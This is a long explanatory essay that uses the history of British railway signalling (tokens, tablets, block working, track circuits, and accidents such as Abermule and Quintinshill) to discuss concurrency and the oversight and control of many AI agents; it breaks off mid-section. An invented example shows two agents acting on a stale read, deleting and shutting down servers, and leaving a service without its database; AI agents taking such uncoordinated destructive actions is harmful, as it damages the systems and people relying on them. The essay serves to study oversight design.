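# What railway safety engineering suggests for overseeing many AI agents

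## What problem did railways solve, and what has it to do with AI agents?

Railway signalling is the set of rules and equipment that railways use to keep trains from colliding. It began in Britain around 1830. Its central idea is that a train may enter a stretch of track only with permission, which normally only one train has at a time. Computer scientists took up the same idea around 1960 for programs that share a machine. The idea matters again because companies now have many AI models working at once on the same files, accounts and computer systems, with nobody approving each action. Whether railway methods would help depends on exactly what problem the railways faced.

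### Why trains need the track to themselves

A train driver controls the train's speed but cannot steer. The rails fix the train's path, and where the line divides, the points (the movable rails at a junction) determine which way it goes. Two trains on the same track therefore cannot swerve round each other, as cars or ships might, and can avoid a collision only by stopping in time.

Trains need a long distance to stop. *Elektronica vervangt hendels en draden* ("Electronics replaces levers and wires"), a Dutch article on signalling, gives a range of 500 to 1,300 metres, depending on the speed and the type of brake, with 1,300 metres for a train at 140 kilometres an hour. Two trains meeting head-on at that speed would have to start braking 2.6 kilometres apart. On a curve or in bad weather, a driver cannot see even a signal from a full stopping distance away, so railways put a warning signal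 well ahead of the one at which the train must stop. A driver who waits to see an obstruction will often brake too late, so someone else has to know the state of the line ahead and tell the driver before it comes into view.

The early railways tried to do this by timing the gaps between trains, a method called time-interval working. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830 with what was probably the first true signalling system, according to Rail Engineer's *Railway 200*, a short history of the subject, and by the mid-1830s most British lines worked in the same way. Men known as policemen, the first signallers, stood at intervals beside the track. If a second train came soon after the first, the policeman gave its driver a hand signal for danger. After a set time, typically five minutes, he would signal caution instead, and after a further interval, clear.

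Suppose a train passes the policeman at ten o'clock and its engine fails two minutes later, beyond a curve. From five past ten the policeman will show caution to the next train, and some minutes later he will show clear. A driver who arrives after that runs at full speed towards the standing train, though nobody has broken a rule. The policeman knows when the first train passed him, but he cannot tell whether it reached the other end of the section. Rail Engineer reports that such accidents happened.

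Trains could collide under this rule even if neither broke down. If the first train travels at 30 kilometres an hour and the second follows five minutes later at 60, the first has a lead of 2.5 kilometres. The second gains half a kilometre every minute, so it catches up after five minutes. The interval protected trains only while they all kept moving at roughly the speeds the rule's makers expected. Railways eventually separated trains by space instead, so that no train could enter a section until someone confirmed that the previous one had left it. This required sending messages faster than a train could travel, which the electric telegraph made possible. Parliament made the method compulsory on British passenger lines only in 1889, after the Armagh accident.

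### Two trains on a single line

The terms computer scientists use for this kind of problem are easiest to understand with a single-track railway. Suppose one track connects two stations, Westham and Eastham, and trains can pass each other at either station but not in between. One train is waiting at Westham to go east, and another is waiting at Eastham to go west.

Mutual exclusion is the requirement that at most one party uses a resource at a time. Here the resource is the single line, and the parties are the two trains. If the railway meets the requirement, the trains cannot collide between the stations.

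But a railway could keep the two trains from ever being on the single line together by never letting either leave. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1977) argued that proving a program with several processes running at once correct requires proving two essentially different types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Loosely, safety means that nothing bad happens, and liveness means that work eventually gets done. For the single line, "the two trains are never on it together" is a safety property, and "each train eventually reaches the other station" is a liveness property. A collision happens at a particular time and place, but a train that never leaves has no identifiable moment of failure, because at any given moment we can say only that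 it has not left yet.

Now suppose the railway divides the line into a western and an eastern half to use it more fully, and allows one train into each. An eastbound train enters the western half, a westbound train enters the eastern half, and they stop face to face at the boundary. Mutual exclusion holds in each half, so the trains don't collide, but each is waiting for the other to clear the track ahead. This is deadlock, a state in which every party waits for another and none can proceed. Someone will have to decide which train backs out.

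Avoiding deadlock does not guarantee liveness either. If trains keep arriving at Westham and the signaller always lets the next eastbound train go first, traffic flows all day while the train at Eastham never moves. Computer scientists call this starvation.

### The same problem inside computers

In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra, a programmer at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, set his colleagues a puzzle, which he recounts in *My recollections of operating system design*. Two programs run at the same time, and each has a "critical section", a part of its work that it must not carry out while the other is in its own critical section. The programs can communicate only by reading and writing values in a shared memory. Dijkstra asked whether one could guarantee that they would never be in their critical sections together, and that a program ready to enter would eventually get its turn. He received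 many solutions, and all of the early ones proved defective when checked.

In his lecture notes *Cooperating sequential processes*, Dijkstra later went through a series of failures that apply directly to the single line. In the railway version, each station has a flag that the other station can see.

- Look at the other flag, and if it is down, raise your own and send the train. Both stations may look at the same moment, see no flag, and send their trains into a collision.
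- Raise your own flag first, then look, and wait for as long as the other flag is up. This is entirely safe. But if both stations raise their flags together, both wait for ever. In an earlier note, *About the sequentiality of process descriptions*, Dijkstra compared the result to two people at a door repeating "After you", and called the solution too safe.
- Raise your flag, look, and if the other is up, lower your own for a while and try again. Usually this works. Two people whose telephone call has dropped do much the same when both redial. Dijkstra rejected it all the same, because two machines might raise and lower their flags in step indefinitely; unlike the two callers, they "might very well be identical".

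The mathematician Theodorus Dekker found the first correct solution. It keeps the safe procedure of raising your own flag before checking the other's, and adds a record of whose turn it is, which is used only when both want to enter at once.

Dijkstra's diagnosis of the problem is more useful here than the solution. When one program checks the state of another, the answer may be out of date before the first program acts on it. Acting on such outdated information is now called a stale read. Experienced engineers made this mistake too. On IBM's System/360 of 1964, a program could add a command to a device's queue after testing whether the device's channel was still busy. Dijkstra writes in his recollections that a "busy" result "can be obsolete a microsecond later", and users had to accept that a command might get lost.

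Dijkstra's solution was to make checking and claiming a single indivisible act, so that nothing could change between the two. He introduced two operations on a shared variable. P, for "pass", waits until the variable reads "free" and in the same instant sets it to "taken". V, for "release" (*vrijgave* in Dutch), sets it back. He named the variable a semaphore, and *About the sequentiality of process descriptions* states that the terminology comes from the railways. Lamport (2021) apparently dates that note to 1962 in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*. Dijkstra's undated note *About semaphores* spells out the comparison. V acts as a "clear track section", while P can be completed only if the signal stands at safe, and passing the signal sets it to unsafe behind the program. The railways had borrowed the semaphore arm from the Admiralty's visual telegraph, and Rail Engineer places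 the first one on the London and Croydon line in 1841. Programmers today call Dijkstra's simplest semaphore a lock, which gives one party exclusive use of a resource until that party releases it. Lamport notes that one of its first uses was to keep two programs from printing on the same printer at once.

Dijkstra also refused to assume anything about how fast the programs ran relative to one another. Some colleagues thought this perverse, since the speeds were often well known. He answered in *Cooperating sequential processes* that it is very hard to verify that such an assumption always holds, and that a system built on it can go wrong when someone installs a faster printer. Time-interval working relied on the same kind of assumption, and a faster locomotive could make it false.

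The borrowed word "semaphore" can mislead, however. A signal arm of the 1840s could not physically stop a train, and a driver who missed or ignored it went straight past. The software semaphore is stronger in one respect, because a program that performs P on a taken semaphore has to wait. But it cannot stop a program that uses the printer without performing P first, so the scheme depends on programmers putting the operation everywhere it belongs.

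### AI agents and oversight

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools might let it edit files, run commands, change a database or send messages. A person states the goal, and the model chooses the actions as it goes.

Suppose a company runs its booking service on two database servers, one live and one spare. A manager has asked one agent to cut costs and another to install updates. At nine o'clock, both agents read the list of servers. The cost agent sees that the spare has done no work for a month and deletes it. The update agent sees that a spare is ready to take over and shuts down the live server to update it. Either action alone would have been harmless, but together they leave the booking service without a database.

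This is a stale read, and ordinary programs can have the same problem. Checking the list again just before acting would shorten the dangerous gap but not close it, for the reason Dijkstra gave. Locking each server separately would not have helped either, because the agents changed different servers. Each agent needed exclusive use of both, and someone had to recognise that beforehand. Dijkstra's programmers could do so because they wrote the programs in advance and could mark where each critical section began and ended, but nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance. His worry about identical parties is also more relevant here than it was in his lectures, since a company may well run many copies of one AI model, although models usually choose their outputs with some randomness, which makes perfect lockstep unlikely. This example is invented, so finding out how often real teams of agents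 fail in such ways would require measurement.

Oversight here means the arrangements by which people, or systems they answer for, permit, watch, stop and investigate what agents do. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how regulators and researchers use "oversight" and "control", finds the two terms muddled, and proposes separating them. Control is operational and acts before or during an event to prevent failure, while oversight reviews what has happened or sets policy. The paper calls the two together supervision. By these definitions, a signal at danger is control and an accident inquiry is oversight. The distinction is useful, but the wider sense of oversight suits the comparison better because railways needed both, and the findings of inquiries repeatedly led to changes in the signals.

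That comparison depends on whether each railway method relies on features that AI agents share with trains or on features that only trains have.

Like trains, agents act independently, may know little about what the others are doing, and take an unpredictable amount of time to finish their work. Railway methods that depend only on these features should also work for agents, and the same mistakes should recur. For example, software that releases a lock after five minutes, on the assumption that its holder must have finished, repeats the mistake of time-interval working.

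Other features seem specific to trains. A train can enter a section only along the rails, so railway engineers know every entrance they have to guard, whereas an agent may be able to reach the same database through several tools. Equipment can detect a train's position, but an agent that has read a list and is about to act on it may leave no trace on the thing it will change. Trains also need distance to brake, while software can refuse an agent's next action at once. However, an agent halted midway through a change may leave the system in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun.

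The hardest of these differences may be how well people know the system they are trying to control. Manheim and Homewood use control theory to argue that control requires a known system and sufficient feedback from it. They argue that designers cannot build controls that prevent failure where the context shifts or nobody has limited the scope of action. Their argument is based on the literature, not an experiment, but it fits the booking service. A railway's track plan shows where two routes cross, but the company's list of two servers didn't show that one of them must always be running.

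## How does a token keep two trains off a single line?

The surest way to prevent collisions on a single line is to run only one engine on it. Railways have long run short branches this way, and the method needs neither signals nor a telegraph. But no second train can use the line, even to follow the first. Later designs let several trains take turns, so each needed some other guarantee that two drivers would not both have permission to enter the line when their trains could collide.

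### The staff and its tickets

A token is a physical or electronic object that a driver must hold before entering a particular single-line section. An early kind was the train staff. Langdon, who ran the Midland Railway's electrical department, likens it to a policeman's baton in *The Application of Electricity to Railway Working* (1897). Each section has one staff, which bears the section's name and fits only the holder made for it.

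On the line between Westham and Eastham, an eastbound driver collects the staff at Westham and gives it up at Eastham. While the driver has it, nobody at either station can hand it to another driver. The staff is a single piece of wood that cannot be in two places, so neither station has to check anything at the other, unlike with Dijkstra's flags.

The staff is much worse for liveness, because once an eastbound train has carried it to Eastham, the next train must be westbound. If two eastbound trains are due in a row, the second has to wait at Westham until somebody brings the staff back, even though the line is empty.

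Railways added paper tickets so that one train could follow another in the same direction. The signaller kept the tickets in a box that only the staff could unlock. To send two trains east, the signaller at Westham put the staff into the box and turned it, which opened the lid and trapped the staff until the lid closed again. The signaller took out a ticket, shut the box and removed the staff, then showed the first driver the staff and handed over the ticket. The second train followed with the staff itself. Nobody at Eastham could send a train against them, because opening the ticket box there also required the staff. The tickets did not keep the two eastbound trains apart. That required block working, which separates trains by space instead of time.

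Staff and ticket works well as long as the signaller knows which train will come last. Suppose the first train leaves Westham with a ticket, and the second breaks down before reaching Westham. The staff is then at Westham with no train to carry it, and a train at Eastham cannot leave without it. Langdon also notes that if an engine failed in the section, a messenger on foot or horseback had to take the staff to the engine coming to help, and that an unplanned special train might have to wait for the staff.

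### Thorpe and Tyer's tablet

Some railways relied on telegraph messages instead of a staff. The timetable fixed where trains would pass each other, and when one ran late, an official telegraphed a change of plan. The Great Eastern Railway worked the single line between Norwich and Brundall this way in 1874.

*Telegraphic Collisions*, a chapter from a nineteenth-century book on railway accidents, describes a collision on the evening of 10 September. A mail train for Norwich was due to wait at Brundall for an express coming the other way. The express was late, so the inspector at Norwich wrote an order for the mail to come on without waiting. He left it unsigned in the telegraph office and went to do other things. The express then arrived, and he let it continue. When he remembered the order and ran back, the operator had already sent it. The inspector telegraphed Brundall to stop the mail,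 but it had left. The trains collided near Thorpe, killing 25 people.

According to the chapter, the company's rules were to blame because they did not require Brundall to send any message back. There may have been earlier warnings. The Great Eastern Railway Society's *The Official Report into the Fatal Collision near Norwich in 1874* (2014), a scan of the inquiry's report, lists all the cancelled or irregular single-line messages sent from Norwich in the previous nine months. But a return message would have solved only part of the problem. After giving the order for the mail train, the inspector could still send the express, whereas with a staff he would have had to hand over the only permission to use the line.

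According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, the telegraph engineer Edward Tyer patented an electrical control for single lines in 1878, after the accident. His system, later called the tablet, kept the staff's rule of one train at a time but had the telegraph's speed. Each end of a section has an instrument holding a stock of tablets, discs engraved with the section's name, and a driver needs a tablet to enter the section. Either station can usually supply one, but the two instruments are wired together so that only one tablet can be out at a time.

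In the version known as No. 6, Langdon explains, each instrument has a slide that delivers a tablet, a switch that locks the slide, and a key that rings the bell at the other station. Pressing the key sends an electric current. The positions of the switch and slide determine whether the current is positive or negative, so the signaller does not choose. Only a positive current can unlock the switch at the other end, and it must last long enough.

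Suppose the signaller at Westham wants to send a train to Eastham and sends a bell code there. If the signaller at Eastham agrees to take the train, they repeat the code and hold the key down on the last stroke, which unlocks the switch at Westham. The pair of instruments then goes through four states.

| State | Tablets out | Westham can send | Eastham can send | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
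| At rest | 0 | Positive | Positive | Eastham holds its key down; Westham turns its switch and draws a tablet |
| Tablet out | 1 | Negative | Positive | The train arrives, and Eastham puts the tablet into its own instrument |
| Tablet received | 0 | Negative | Negative | Eastham rings Westham; Westham turns its switch back and closes its empty slide |
| Westham reset | 0 | Positive | Negative | Westham acknowledges, and its current resets Eastham's instrument |

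After the last step both instruments are at rest again, and either station may ask for a tablet.

A second tablet cannot come out while the first is with the train. To release one, Eastham's instrument would need a positive current from Westham, and Westham can send only a negative one. Westham's instrument cannot release another either, because its slide is still open and a catch stops it from closing fully without a tablet in it. If the train goes only part of the way and comes back, the signaller at Westham can put the tablet into that slide, and the instruments then return to rest.

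The important step is turning Westham's switch. That one movement frees a tablet at Westham and stops Westham from freeing one at Eastham. Tyer's switch did with metal parts much what Dijkstra's P operation did in software some eighty years later.

Langdon considers a possible loophole in which the signaller at Westham holds the key too long on the first ring. That ring is only an enquiry, but it also sends a positive current, so the signaller at Eastham could draw a tablet that nobody had meant to offer. Langdon answers that this would break the regulations but do no harm, because no other tablet could then come out. The limit of one tablet therefore holds even if the signallers do things in the wrong order.

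It does depend on the wiring. Westham's instrument responds to any positive current that lasts long enough, whether or not Eastham sent it.

### Two tablets at Park Hall

Early on 18 January 1918, two goods trains collided head-on at Park Hall, near Oswestry on the Cambrian Railways, killing a fireman. Both drivers had looked at their tablets, which were right for the section. The Board of Trade (1918) report concluded that two tablets for the same section had been out at once.

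At night the railway closed an intermediate station and worked the seven miles between Oswestry and Ellesmere as one long section. The instruments for this section differed from Tyer's usual ones but used positive and negative currents in a similar way. Evans, the signaller at Ellesmere, said he had asked for a tablet at 1.29 a.m. and drawn it as normal for a goods train from Wrexham. Edwards, at Oswestry, denied knowing about this. He said his indicator still showed the line clear when he took a tablet for a train going the other way. Each man's register agreed with his account.

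When Edwards asked for his tablet, Evans thought the Wrexham train was on the line, so he telephoned to ask, "Has the goods arrived?" Edwards replied that it had, apparently thinking of an earlier goods train, which had cleared the section forty minutes before. J. W. Pringle, the inspector who completed the inquiry, thought that adding the word "Wrexham" to the question would have prevented the accident. He also thought Evans should have doubted the answer, since a train of 46 vehicles could hardly have reached Oswestry so soon.

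A misunderstanding on the telephone might explain why Evans agreed to release a second tablet, but not why the instruments let him. Pringle could not establish the cause. He thought an accidental contact between wires at Ellesmere might have contributed, and he wanted the company to move its telephone circuits off the tablet instruments' wires. He also suspected that one or both signallers had something to hide and had not followed the regulations. Langdon had warned two decades earlier that a current from a neighbouring wire could produce a false "line clear" on signalling instruments. A wrong-side failure is a fault that makes equipment permit more than is safe. If there was one at Park Hall, the logic of the tablet was sound and the accident happened because the designers were wrong about what a current meant.

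### The wrong tablet at Abermule

Three years later, on 26 January 1921, the same railway had a far worse collision, even though the instruments worked this time. A slow train and an express collided head-on near Abermule, in mid-Wales, and 17 people died. Pringle investigated again, for the Ministry of Transport (1921).

Abermule lay between two single-line sections, one to Montgomery and the other to Newtown. The slow train from Montgomery and the express from Newtown were due to pass each other in the station at about five past twelve. The two tablet instruments, one for each section, stood in a room beside the booking office, across the line from the signal box. The rules allowed only two of the four staff on duty to touch the instruments: Frank Lewis, who was standing in for the stationmaster, and Jones, the signaller. The others were Rogers, a porter aged 17, and Thompson, a clerk aged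 15.

At 11.52 Jones released a tablet at Montgomery for the slow train. He telephoned down the line, learned that the express was on time, told Rogers, and left for the signal box. At 11.56 Newtown asked for a tablet for the express. Rogers answered the bell and released one. He then walked to a set of levers at the far end of the station to prepare the points, without telling Lewis or Jones what he had done. Lewis had come back late from his meal and gone straight back out to find a wagon for a track inspector. When the express left Newtown at 11.59, nobody was in the room to hear the bell that announced it.

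The slow train came in at 12.02. Thompson took the tablet from its crew, meaning to put it back in the Montgomery instrument, but met Lewis hurrying in and gave it to him instead. Thompson testified that he asked Lewis to change the tablet while he collected the tickets. Lewis thought he said the train was going on, and assumed Thompson had already changed the tablet. Lewis asked where the express was. "About Moat Lane," said Thompson, naming a junction beyond Newtown. That had been true about seven minutes earlier. From this stale read, Lewis concluded that the express was late and that the slow train should go on to Newtown and pass it there.

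Lewis ran along the platform and, without looking at the tablet, handed it to the fireman in its holder. The driver was on the ground oiling the engine, and neither he nor the fireman can have examined the tablet before they left. Jones had cleared the signals because Thompson told him the train was going. Rogers, at his levers, was puzzled to find the points set for the slow train, but he saw Lewis wave it away and decided that the passing place must have changed. He then worked the lever that let the last signal clear. Each man assumed from somebody else's action that the matter had been settled.

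The trains met about a mile from the station. The driver of the express, badly hurt, kept asking his fireman, John Owen, whether they had carried the right tablet. Owen crawled under a wrecked carriage to look and found both trains' tablets. Both were number 18, but the express's was for Newtown to Abermule and the slow train's was for Montgomery to Abermule.

So the rule of one tablet per section had held throughout. The express was carrying the Newtown section's tablet, and the Montgomery section's tablet was still out because nobody had put it back when the slow train arrived. If Lewis had tried to draw a Newtown tablet for the slow train, the instrument would have stayed locked, and its indicator already showed that a tablet was out for a train coming towards him. But the instrument locked only the tablets, so a train could still leave if nobody tried to draw one.

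The failure was in matching the tablet to the train and the section ahead. Tyer's system did have a check of this kind at the instruments, where tablets for neighbouring sections had round, square or triangular holes so that a signaller could not put one into the wrong instrument. No similar mechanism connected the tablet to the track, so as the train left, the only check was for someone to read the station names in raised letters on the disc. Lewis, the fireman and the driver all had the chance to read them. Both crew members on the express had read theirs at Newtown.

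Software could fail in the same way. A permission system might issue at most one permit per database and still let an agent with a permit for one database alter another, if it did not check the permit against the action when the agent acted.

Abermule also showed a weakness in requiring cooperation from the far end. Newtown could not draw a tablet until someone at Abermule agreed, so the staff there should have known the express was coming, but only Rogers did. He sent the same current that Lewis or Jones would have sent, and the instruments could not detect whether it came from an authorised person or a boy who happened to be nearby.

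Pringle found that both boys had been using the instruments for some time and that their seniors knew. The permanent stationmaster, who was on leave, disputed this, saying that Rogers could use them only under supervision and Thompson not at all. A district inspector had seen the porter use them about twice, with the stationmaster in the room, and had allowed it as training. The staff could not blame the workload, since the station had 22 trains to handle that day and trains had to pass each other there only twice. Pringle put half the responsibility for the collision on the dead driver and fireman.

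### Three proposals, and what the inspector doubted

After the accident people sent in many suggestions, which Pringle sorted into three groups.

Some wanted tokens that were easier to tell apart, perhaps with a different colour for each section. Pringle answered that colours fade and get dirty, and that crews might not remember which colour belonged where. He preferred using tablets and staffs on alternate sections, so that the wrong token would have the wrong shape, but he doubted that this would necessarily add any safety, and it would make tokens harder to exchange at speed. His main objection to any marking was that the station names were already legible, and no colour would help if neither the person giving the token nor the person receiving it looked. Owen, who had checked his own tablet that morning, agreed. Pringle may have been a little too strict, since a person can notice a wrong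 shape without meaning to inspect it. But the slow train's tablet was inside a holder, which would have hidden part of the difference.

A second group wanted the instruments moved into the signal boxes, so that one person would be responsible for them. Pringle thought this would probably have prevented the Abermule accident, but some boxes were too small, and small stations might need more staff. He also pointed out that the only other head-on collision on such a line had happened with the instruments in signal boxes. He dated that collision to January 1917, which looks like a slip, because he almost certainly meant Park Hall. Park Hall was on the same railway, and in his April 1918 report on it he described it as apparently the first collision of its kind that the Board of Trade had investigated.

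The third group proposed connecting the token instrument to the signal at the end of the platform. The signaller would be unable to clear that signal until someone had drawn a token from the instrument for the section ahead. This is a form of interlocking, meaning machinery that prevents conflicting settings. At Abermule it would have kept the signal towards Newtown at danger, regardless of what Lewis believed or what was in the holder. For the collision to happen, the driver would have had to pass a red signal as well as fail to read the tablet.

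Pringle called this perhaps the best of the proposals, assuming that staff used the instruments properly and drivers obeyed the signals. He was not sure that it would have prevented the earlier collision. Park Hall shows why, because both tablets there had come out of the correct instruments, so the interlocking would have allowed both signals to clear. Drivers also did not always obey signals. A later Ministry of Transport report describes how, in January 1931, a newspaper train left Thorpe-le-Soken, in Essex, against the signals and ran for over two miles along the wrong single line before it hit an engine head-on. Its driver and fireman were killed.

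Pringle recommended the interlocking for passing places where the instruments could not go in the signal box, and suggested it for some others. He thought single lines had such a good record that it was hard to justify extra precautions at every station.

### The radio token

Signallers in Britain still use electric tokens, and RSSB's *Electric token block regulations* (2022) is part of the national rule book. But each token section needs an instrument at each end and a link between them, which is expensive on a long rural line with few trains. In the early 1980s, British engineers replaced the physical token with a radio message. *Radio Electronic Token Block (RETB)*, a reference page on the system, dates its first use to October 1984, on the line from Dingwall to Kyle of Lochalsh. RETB is now used only in Scotland.

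The driver stops at a board at the end of the passing loop, calls the control centre and asks for the token. Network Rail's *RETB* explains that to receive the token, the driver must press a button in the cab as the signaller issues it. The section's limits then appear on a small screen. The driver tells the signaller that the token is on display, asks for permission to go, and may leave only once the signaller gives it. At the other end, the driver stops again and sends the token back, and the screen goes blank. According to a Network Rail standard excerpted by GlobalSpec, an exchange of data confirms that the token has left the cab and returned to the central computer before the section is released. That computer, the interlocking, will not issue two conflicting tokens.

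This design prevents part of what went wrong at Abermule. Each cab unit has its own four-digit number, which forms part of every message, so only the intended train can receive the token. Nobody on a platform can pick up a used token and hand it to the next driver. However, the token goes to the right train only if the signaller enters the right number when the train joins the system. Keeping the train within the section its token covers still depends on the driver reading the screen and waiting for permission, although since 2003 equipment at the stop boards has been able to brake a train that leaves without the proper token.

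Unlike the tablet instruments, the central computer also records that a train is still standing in the loop after its driver returns the token, and it will not let another train onto the same track. This record is based on token exchanges and drivers' reports. After leaving a loop, the driver must tell the signaller when the whole train has passed a marker on the single line, and the signaller types this in. If the driver reports this too soon, the computer will show the track behind the marker as clear while the last coach is still on it.

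## How does anyone know that the track ahead is empty?

The computer behind Scotland's radio tokens treats a piece of track as clear once a driver reports having left it. In an older British method, absolute block working, a signaller at each end of a stretch of track watches the trains and tells the other which have entered and which have left. By 1872 railways used this method on 44 per cent of British lines. It suits double track, where each track normally carries trains in one direction and the main danger is a train running into the back of the one ahead.

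### From the offer to the release

Suppose the railway from Westham to Eastham now has two tracks, with a new signal box halfway along at Midham. The track between two boxes is a block section, and normally only one train may occupy it. A telegraph wire connects the boxes, with a bell at each end. Each box also has an indicator for the section, which the signaller at Midham can set to "normal" (meaning blocked), "line clear" or "train on line". An ordinary passenger train is waiting at Westham to go east. In the steps below, each station's name refers to its signaller.

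1. Westham sends one beat on the bell to call attention, and Midham repeats it. Westham then sends three beats, a pause and one more, which asks whether the line is clear for an ordinary passenger train.
2. Midham checks that the last train has gone and that the track is clear to a point some way beyond Midham's first stop signal, in case the driver brakes late. Midham then repeats the code and turns the indicator to "line clear". Westham may now clear the signals.
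3. As the train passes the last signal at Westham, Westham sends two beats. Midham repeats them and turns the indicator to "train on line".
4. When the train passes Midham, the signaller there puts the signals back to danger behind it and looks for the red lamp on its last vehicle.
5. If the lamp is there, Midham sends two beats, a pause and one more, meaning "train out of section". Westham repeats this, and Midham turns the indicator back to "normal". Westham may now offer another train.

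The tail lamp matters because couplings sometimes broke, and an engine could then arrive with only some of its coaches while the rest stood in the section. A signaller who sees the lamp knows that the whole train has left, without counting the coaches. If there is no lamp, the signaller keeps the section closed and warns the boxes on both sides. The signaller does the same when the lamp has merely gone out, which delays trains but endangers nobody.

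The signallers use only a few dozen codes, each with a fixed meaning. The codes in these steps don't need to name a particular train, because only one should be in the section. If there are two, a message can be misunderstood, as happened at Clayton Tunnel, near Brighton, in August 1861. A faulty signal had let a second train follow the first into the tunnel. The signaller at the far end telegraphed that the line was clear, meaning that the first train had come out. The signaller at the near end thought he meant the second, which had stopped inside, and let in a third. The collision killed 23 people. The telephone question at Park Hall, "Has the goods arrived?", was ambiguous in the same way.

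A signaller who repeats a code proves that they heard it, but not that they have acted on it. The rule is therefore stricter for the emergency code, six beats for "obstruction danger". The signaller who receives it must put the signals to danger before repeating it.

The signaller at Midham needs no code for "no", because the indicator stays at "normal" if no answer arrives, whether the line is blocked, the signaller has fallen asleep or the wire has broken. At Norwich in 1874, by contrast, the inspector's order needed no reply.

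However, the bells and indicators cover only trains that enter a section at one end and leave it at the other. Around the signal box, signallers may move trains from track to track without asking anyone, and they have to see and remember where they put each one.

### The train outside the window

On 22 May 1915 a signaller at Quintinshill, just north of the English border, forgot about a train standing in front of his signal box. About 226 people died, more than in any other British railway accident.

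The box controlled part of the Caledonian Railway's double-track main line, with a loop on each side where slow trains could wait. Two overnight expresses from London were running late that morning, so the railway sent a northbound local train ahead of them, planning to move it out of their way at Quintinshill. Because the northbound loop was already full, George Meakin, the night signaller, reversed the local train onto the southbound main line, which the rules allowed if he took certain precautions. He then let a southbound train of empty coal wagons into the other loop.

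Meakin's relief, James Tinsley, had arrived on the local train at about half past six. The shift should have changed at six, but the signallers had a private arrangement that let the day man arrive late. To hide this, Meakin wrote the train movements after six on a sheet of paper, and Tinsley copied them into the register so that the handwriting would change at the right time (Wilkinson, 2020, *The Quintinshill Disaster and Britain’s Railways During the First World War*).

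Tinsley was busy with this when the signaller at Kirkpatrick, the next box to the north, offered him a southbound troop train at 6.42. He accepted it and cleared his signals a few minutes later. At 6.49 the troop train hit the local head-on. About a minute later the second express ran into the wreckage, and fire spread through the troop train's wooden, gas-lit carriages. The Spectator (1915) reported that Tinsley "frankly admitted" at the inquiry that he had forgotten the local train.

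The block instruments did not stop him because they showed the section as empty. The coal train had come from Kirkpatrick, and one of the two men had correctly reported it out of the section at 6.34. The local train had come from the south and crossed over, so the signaller at Kirkpatrick had never sent it and did not know it was there.

The railway had three precautions for this situation. First, the signaller at Quintinshill should have sent Kirkpatrick a "blocking back" code, which would have barred Kirkpatrick from offering another southbound train until Quintinshill cancelled it. The code was due during the handover between two signallers, but neither sent it, and each later said that the other had sent the message about the coal train.

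Second, he should have put a metal collar on the lever of the southbound signal, so that nobody could pull it without taking the collar off. Rail magazine points out that this would have slowed or stopped the troop train before it reached the local. Both men admitted they did not regularly use the collars.

Under the third precaution, Rule 55, if a train stood on a main line for more than three minutes, the driver had to send someone to the box to remind the signaller of it, check that a collar was in place and sign the register. The local's fireman, George Hutchinson, went to the box and signed with a pen that Tinsley handed him over his shoulder. He did not mention the train or look for a collar, and Wilkinson reports that he testified to signing as a formality.

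These precautions were less independent than they seem. The signaller had to take the first two himself, soon after moving the train. At Quintinshill two men shared the work during those minutes, so each could assume the other had taken them. Only Rule 55 involved someone who could not have forgotten where the train was, but he could sign the book without checking anything.

Lieutenant-Colonel Edward Druitt, who held the inquiry for the Board of Trade, blamed the two signallers, and a court sent both to prison. Wilkinson objects that Druitt relied heavily on an internal enquiry by the Caledonian Railway. Both signallers admitted the main facts, so the objection bears more on who else was to blame than on what happened. Their union, the National Union of Railwaymen, blamed the company. The National Archives' *The Centenary of the Quintinshill Rail Disaster* describes a letter in which the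 union said that "Electric Tracking", which the company had not introduced, would have prevented the accident.

Druitt agreed that this equipment, now called a track circuit, would have prevented the accident. But he considered Quintinshill a low priority for one, because the layout was simple and the signaller had a good view of the trains, as Tinsley did on the morning of the accident.

### Detecting a train through the rails

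A track circuit detects a train because the train's wheels and axles connect the two rails. In the simplest kind, engineers insulate a length of track from the track on either side. They connect a battery across the rails at one end and a relay, which is a switch worked by an electromagnet, at the other. When the track is empty, current flows along one rail, through the electromagnet and back along the other rail. The electromagnet holds the switch up, which means "clear". When a train arrives, its wheels and axles give the current an easier path. Too little current then reaches the electromagnet to hold the switch up, so the switch drops, which means "occupied".

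A track circuit uses current to show that the track is empty. If a wire breaks or the battery goes flat, the current stops, the relay drops, and the signaller sees "occupied". This may stop trains for no reason, but it will not cause a collision. If engineers had instead fitted a pedal beside the rail, so that passing wheels switched a current on, a broken wire would look the same to the signaller as an empty track.

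Engineers call a design fail-safe if its expected faults leave it in the more restrictive state. A fault that leaves it in a less restrictive state is a wrong-side failure, such as the one the inspector suspected at Park Hall. A design can be fail-safe against some faults but not others, and replacing relays with computers brings new faults. In 2017, for example, signalling computers on the Cambrian lines lost speed restrictions.

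Unlike signallers' messages, a track circuit keeps working when people are distracted and needs no report from the train's crew. It also detects a train however it reached the section, even if it crossed over from the other track, and it detects coaches left behind by a broken coupling.

But a signaller may ignore an indicator, so a track circuit protects trains better if it also controls the signals. A Ministry of Transport report describes such an arrangement at Pollokshields in Glasgow in 1951. The block instruments there did not control the signals, so a signaller could clear a signal without the next box's consent. But a train on the track circuit through the station locked one of the signals leading there at danger. A similar lock at Quintinshill would have kept the signal at danger even if Tinsley had pulled his lever.

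However, each false "occupied" reading holds up traffic until someone finds the fault or a way to work round it, and staff may come to expect the next one to be false too. Another Ministry of Transport report, on a collision at Polmont in 1962, mentions a track circuit that had been failing on and off all night. Around the change of shift, signallers let a passenger train into a section before the goods train ahead had left it.

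### Fort Totten

A track circuit can also fail dangerously, by showing occupied track as empty. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes such a failure on the Washington metro. Nine people died on 22 June 2009 when a train near Fort Totten station ran into the back of another that the track circuit had not detected.

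Metrorail's track circuits used a coded audio signal instead of a steady current. A transmitter in an equipment room sent the signal to one end of a length of track, and a cable brought it back from the other end to a receiver in the same room. If the signal was strong enough and had the right code, the receiver energised the relay, which indicated that the track was clear. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the relay lost power, indicating that the track was occupied.

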